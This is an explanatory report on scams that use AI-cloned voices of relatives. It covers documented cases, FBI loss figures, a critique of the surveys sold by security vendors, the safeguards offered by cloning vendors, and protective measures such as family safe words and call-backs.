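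Knowing about deepfakes has also led people to recommend tests that may stop working. Hong Kong police advised the public to ask callers to turn their heads each way and watch for anything odd in the picture. Prakash suggested asking the person to pick up a pencil or use a different light source. Almost any such request would have exposed the Arup call because it was a recording, but a live face swap can respond and will pass more of these tests as the software improves. A question about shared knowledge, like the one at Ferrari, should work for longer because cloning a voice doesn't copy the person's memories, although a fraudster who has read their emails may know the answer.

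A call-back or an independent second approval can work however convincing the fake is, but it delays the payment. A finance department that makes hundreds of payments a day cannot phone someone about each one, which is presumably why Ajder reserved the checklist for "big transfers". The company then has to decide what counts as big, and add up related payments so that a fraudster cannot avoid the checks by splitting a large sum into smaller ones.

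## How are families targeted, and what protects them?

In a European Business Magazine interview, apparently from about 2024, Ajder described criminals who clone the voice of someone the victim loves and make that person seem to be in danger and short of money. He said that these technologies can "hack the human mind, so to speak". A company can require a second person to approve large payments, but families rarely have such a rule, and a fraudster posing as a frightened child can exploit that.

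### Why people don't check

Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother who received such a call, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* quotes her written testimony, in which she asked how often anyone stops a loved one in despair "to validate their identity" and answered "more than likely, never". Not checking is normally sensible, because nearly every call in a daughter's voice does come from the daughter, and demanding proof from a child in trouble would seem heartless.

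Arshad (2026) interviewed Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, for *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*. Hyun's research finds that people also become less wary when the timbre of a voice, its characteristic sound, resembles that of someone they know. If a resemblance is enough, the clone doesn't have to be perfect, and a good human mimic would benefit too.

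The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American group that promotes online safety, describes a typical story that scammers tell grandparents, in which a grandchild has driven drunk and injured a pregnant woman or a diplomat. The shock makes it hard to think, and the grandchild's supposed guilt is a plausible reason to keep the matter quiet.

In May 2026, a man telephoned Deborah Del Mastro in Martinez, California, and said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played what sounded like the daughter crying and apologising, then cut it off. He ordered Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and told her to leave the house. She followed instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. The scam ended when she rang her daughter, who had been at work all along. The voice said only a few words, and most parents have little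 idea how an adult child sounds in a panic, so even a poor imitation might have worked.

### What happened to three families

In a 2023 phone call, a man told DeStefano that he had her 15-year-old daughter and demanded $1 million. When she balked, he lowered the demand to $50,000, according to Futurism. Before paying anything, DeStefano learned that her daughter was safe. "It was completely her voice," she told a television station. Her statement is the main evidence of cloning, and no recording of the call seems to be public.

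**The Perkin family, 2023.** A supposed lawyer told an elderly Canadian couple that their son Benjamin had killed an American diplomat in a car accident and was in jail. The lawyer then appeared to put Benjamin on the phone, and the speaker said he loved them and needed money for legal fees. They sent more than $15,000 through a Bitcoin terminal and did not get it back, according to *Scammers are using voice-cloning A.I. tools to sound like victims' relatives* (Mollman, 2023). The real Benjamin said the voice was "close enough for my parents to truly believe" it was him. He was describing what his parents had heard, and an impressionist could also have sounded close enough to convince them. There is no public recording of the call.

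**A father's voice notes, 2026.** A Hong Kong man received a WhatsApp voice message, apparently from his father, asking for an urgent transfer of HK$1 million. He went on to send the fraudsters HK$10 million (about $1.27 million). TechRadar's *WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million* reported the case in August 2026, citing a Hong Kong police website. Voice messages suit a fraudster with a text-to-speech program, who can prepare each one in advance and never has to answer a question on the spot. Unlike an ordinary phone call, they also leave a file that investigators can examine. But neither the messages in this case nor any analysis of them seems to be public, so outsiders have only the official account that AI produced the voice.

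The evidence is therefore no better than in most of the company cases. The EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation), an American digital rights group, says it cannot know what technology the scammers in such stories used, or whether the calls were "just really good impersonations". Guardio's *That Wasn't Your Son Calling* says nobody has independently confirmed a clone in any documented case. Guardio sells protection against scams and would gain from presenting the threat as proven, so its admission is more believable. Still, cloning is cheap and convincing enough that some of these callers probably used it.

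### How common are these scams?

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. The complaints were about 2% of all those made to its Internet Crime Complaint Center that year, and the losses were about 4% of the total. The report was the first in the series to give losses from AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so there is no earlier figure to show whether these losses are rising.

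The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions AI. The total therefore includes complaints from people who wrongly blamed AI and leaves out complaints from people who never suspected it.

Very little of the $893 million was lost to scams that cloned a relative's voice. Investment scams account for $632 million. The FBI puts losses from "distress" scams, in which a fraudster uses voice cloning to imitate a loved one in trouble, at just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of the total. Some fake kidnappings may be counted as extortion instead, but adding all $2.9 million of AI-related extortion would still leave the share below 1%. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the FBI's categories add up to only about $799 million, leaving some $95 million unsorted.

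Some stories about cloned relatives still cite the larger figure. The Standard's *20 minutes of terror*, an AFP report on a mother who thought she had heard her son on the phone, mentions the $893 million without separating out the family scams.

Many victims don't complain to the FBI. PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Now Fakes the Whole Meeting* says congressional researchers estimate that fewer than 5% of voice-clone victims report their losses, but it does not name the research, so the estimate is hard to check. If the estimate is right, and unreported losses are as large on average as reported ones, scams using cloned voices of relatives cost Americans more than $100 million in 2025.

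Surveys suggest that the problem is far more widespread. Starling Bank found that 28% of UK adults, which would be about 15 million people, thought they had been targeted by an AI voice-cloning scam in the year to 23 August 2024, according to ICAEW's *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* (2025). But those targeted did not necessarily lose anything, and someone who hung up on a suspicious caller can only guess whether the voice was cloned. The listening experiments give little reason to trust such guesses.

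McAfee, which sells security software, reported in 2023 that one in four adults had either experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Including people who only know a victim inflates the figure, because many people can know the same victim. Suppose that only 1% of people have experienced such a scam, and that each person would hear about it if it happened to any of 30 friends and relatives. The chance that at least one of the 30 has experienced it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, which would be enough to produce McAfee's result.

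Guardio also cites a McAfee finding that 77% of people who received a convincing cloned call lost money. If that applied to everyone in Starling's 28%, more than a fifth of British adults would have lost money to a cloned voice in a single year, which isn't credible. The two companies must have counted different things. McAfee's respondents may have judged a call "convincing" because they paid.

Such surveys can show that many people have heard of these scams and believe they have encountered one. They can't show how many scams used cloned voices, and the companies that commission the surveys benefit from alarming answers. Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance asked about scams of every kind and got a more modest result. Arshad reports their estimate that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, and their finding that 12% of the scams people described involved AI or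 a deepfake. That share also depends on victims knowing what had fooled them, and it doesn't separate scams that cloned a relative's voice from those that used fake celebrities or investment advisers.

### What Ajder tells the public

Ajder's message to the public is mostly that people should not have to spot cloned voices themselves. "For the everyday person, it is just not fair to expect them" to do so, Ajder said in an interview that KEYT, a Californian television station, had carried by May 2026. Ajder added, "I struggle with it. Most people do." The admission carries some weight because Ajder is a specialist, and it agrees with the listening experiments.

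Ajder had made a similar point about online fakes in general on Irish radio. RTÉ's *The ongoing battle to separate real content from online fakes* reports that Ajder called it unfair to expect ordinary listeners to become "a digital Sherlock", and suggested instead that media companies adopt standards such as C2PA. That may help someone watching a video on a social network, but it doesn't help a grandparent who answers the telephone, because an ordinary call has no record of origin attached.

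If the public can't be expected to detect clones, the companies that sell cloning tools bear more responsibility for preventing misuse, as Ajder's "perverse customer journey" also implies. ElevenLabs, whose software Barrington and colleagues used in their listening tests, said in January 2023 that it was seeing more misuse. The next day, it restricted cloning to paying customers. Mollman reports that the company argued card payments would make users less anonymous, but a $5 subscription is a small expense for someone hoping to steal $15,000.

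Arshad recounts that Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice cloning products in March 2025. Researchers could easily clone a voice from publicly available audio with four of them, including ElevenLabs. These four only required users to tick a box saying they had the right to do so. The other two companies, Descript and Resemble AI, had made it harder to clone someone without consent. Safeguards are evidently possible, but a fraudster will choose a product without them.

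### Safe words and call-backs

That leaves families to protect themselves. Ajder does not appear to have publicly recommended a safe word, a secret word agreed in advance to prove identity on a call, but many others have. The FBI (2024) advised families in December 2024 to create "a secret word or phrase". In the same notice, it told people to look for subtle flaws in images and videos, such as distorted hands. Ajder thinks it is unfair to expect people to do this sort of detective work.

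For a family safe word, the EFF suggests an inside joke or another word that is easy to remember in a panic and isn't public. A safe word works because a clone copies only the sound of a voice. Asking for it takes seconds and works even when the real relative's phone is off. The EFF points out that asking also gives the listener a minute to think.

A family's secret word may not help someone who panics. Hany Farid, the Berkeley expert on synthetic content, likes the idea but told Scientific American that it depends on people having "the clarity of mind to remember to ask". They may also forget the word. Farid and his wife have one, and he recommends that couples quiz each other now and then because they so rarely use it. The EFF suggests writing the word down, because a scammer is unlikely to break into the house to find it. Families can also give the secret away. When one of the magazine's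 editors proposed a question that only relatives could answer, a relative immediately posted the answer in a group text, and they had to choose another question.

A safe word is harder to rely on in a fake kidnapping, because the fraudster controls who speaks. Del Mastro heard crying and then a man shouting orders. Had she asked for a safe word, he could have said that her daughter was in no state to talk, or threatened to hurt her for the delay. A frightened parent might not dare to treat that as proof of a scam. The Hong Kong man was in a better position, because he could have replied to the first voice note by asking for the word and had time to think without anyone on the line.

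Calling back requires no preparation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, tells people "Don't trust the voice" and advises them to ring the person the caller claims to be, on a number they know. If nobody answers, it suggests trying another relative or a friend. A reader named Sue commented under this advice in March 2023 that two callers had sounded just like her grandson. She told the caller to ring his parents for help and hung up.

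Hanging up and dialling a relative's number is safer than trusting the number on the screen, which can be faked. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) reports that when Sharon Brightwell's phone rang in July 2025, it showed her daughter's number, and she heard what seemed to be her daughter's voice. Faking the displayed number doesn't normally redirect outgoing calls, so dialling the daughter should still reach her. Replying within a messaging app is less safe, because a fraudster who has taken over the relative's account will receive the message.

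Call-backs fail when the victim is afraid to hang up or the relative doesn't answer. A fraudster posing as a kidnapper can forbid the parent to end the call. If the fraudster instead claims that a son is in a police cell, the son's failure to answer his phone seems to confirm the story. The FTC's advice to try other people helps when the relative doesn't answer. A parent who is afraid to hang up can text the child from the same phone or get someone else in the house to ring.

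Nobody appears to have tested either method in a controlled trial. The National Cybersecurity Alliance calls a safe word "your only foolproof line of defense" on a website where visitors can talk to an AI that may cry or yell at them. The site is a demonstration and doesn't measure whether families with a safe word lose less money. A proper trial would have to give safe words to some families and not others, then stage distressing calls months later, which would be hard to justify ethically.

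The published cases offer some support for call-backs. Del Mastro's ordeal ended when she reached her daughter. The mother in the AFP report said that "nothing could have convinced me that this was a scam" until her son sent a selfie from the game he was attending. AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes a father named Schildhorn who learned the truth when his son rang him on video. In the last two cases the child made contact, so they show that hearing from the real person can end the deception, but not that frightened parents will think to call. Journalists also favour scams that came to light this way, and would rarely cover an attempt that a safe word stopped within seconds.

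A safe word and a return call work better together. If someone can't remember the safe word, WeLiveSecurity, a security company's website, advises them to hang up and call the number in their address book. A relative who is really in trouble may forget the word too, so a family that hears a wrong answer should call back rather than refuse to help.
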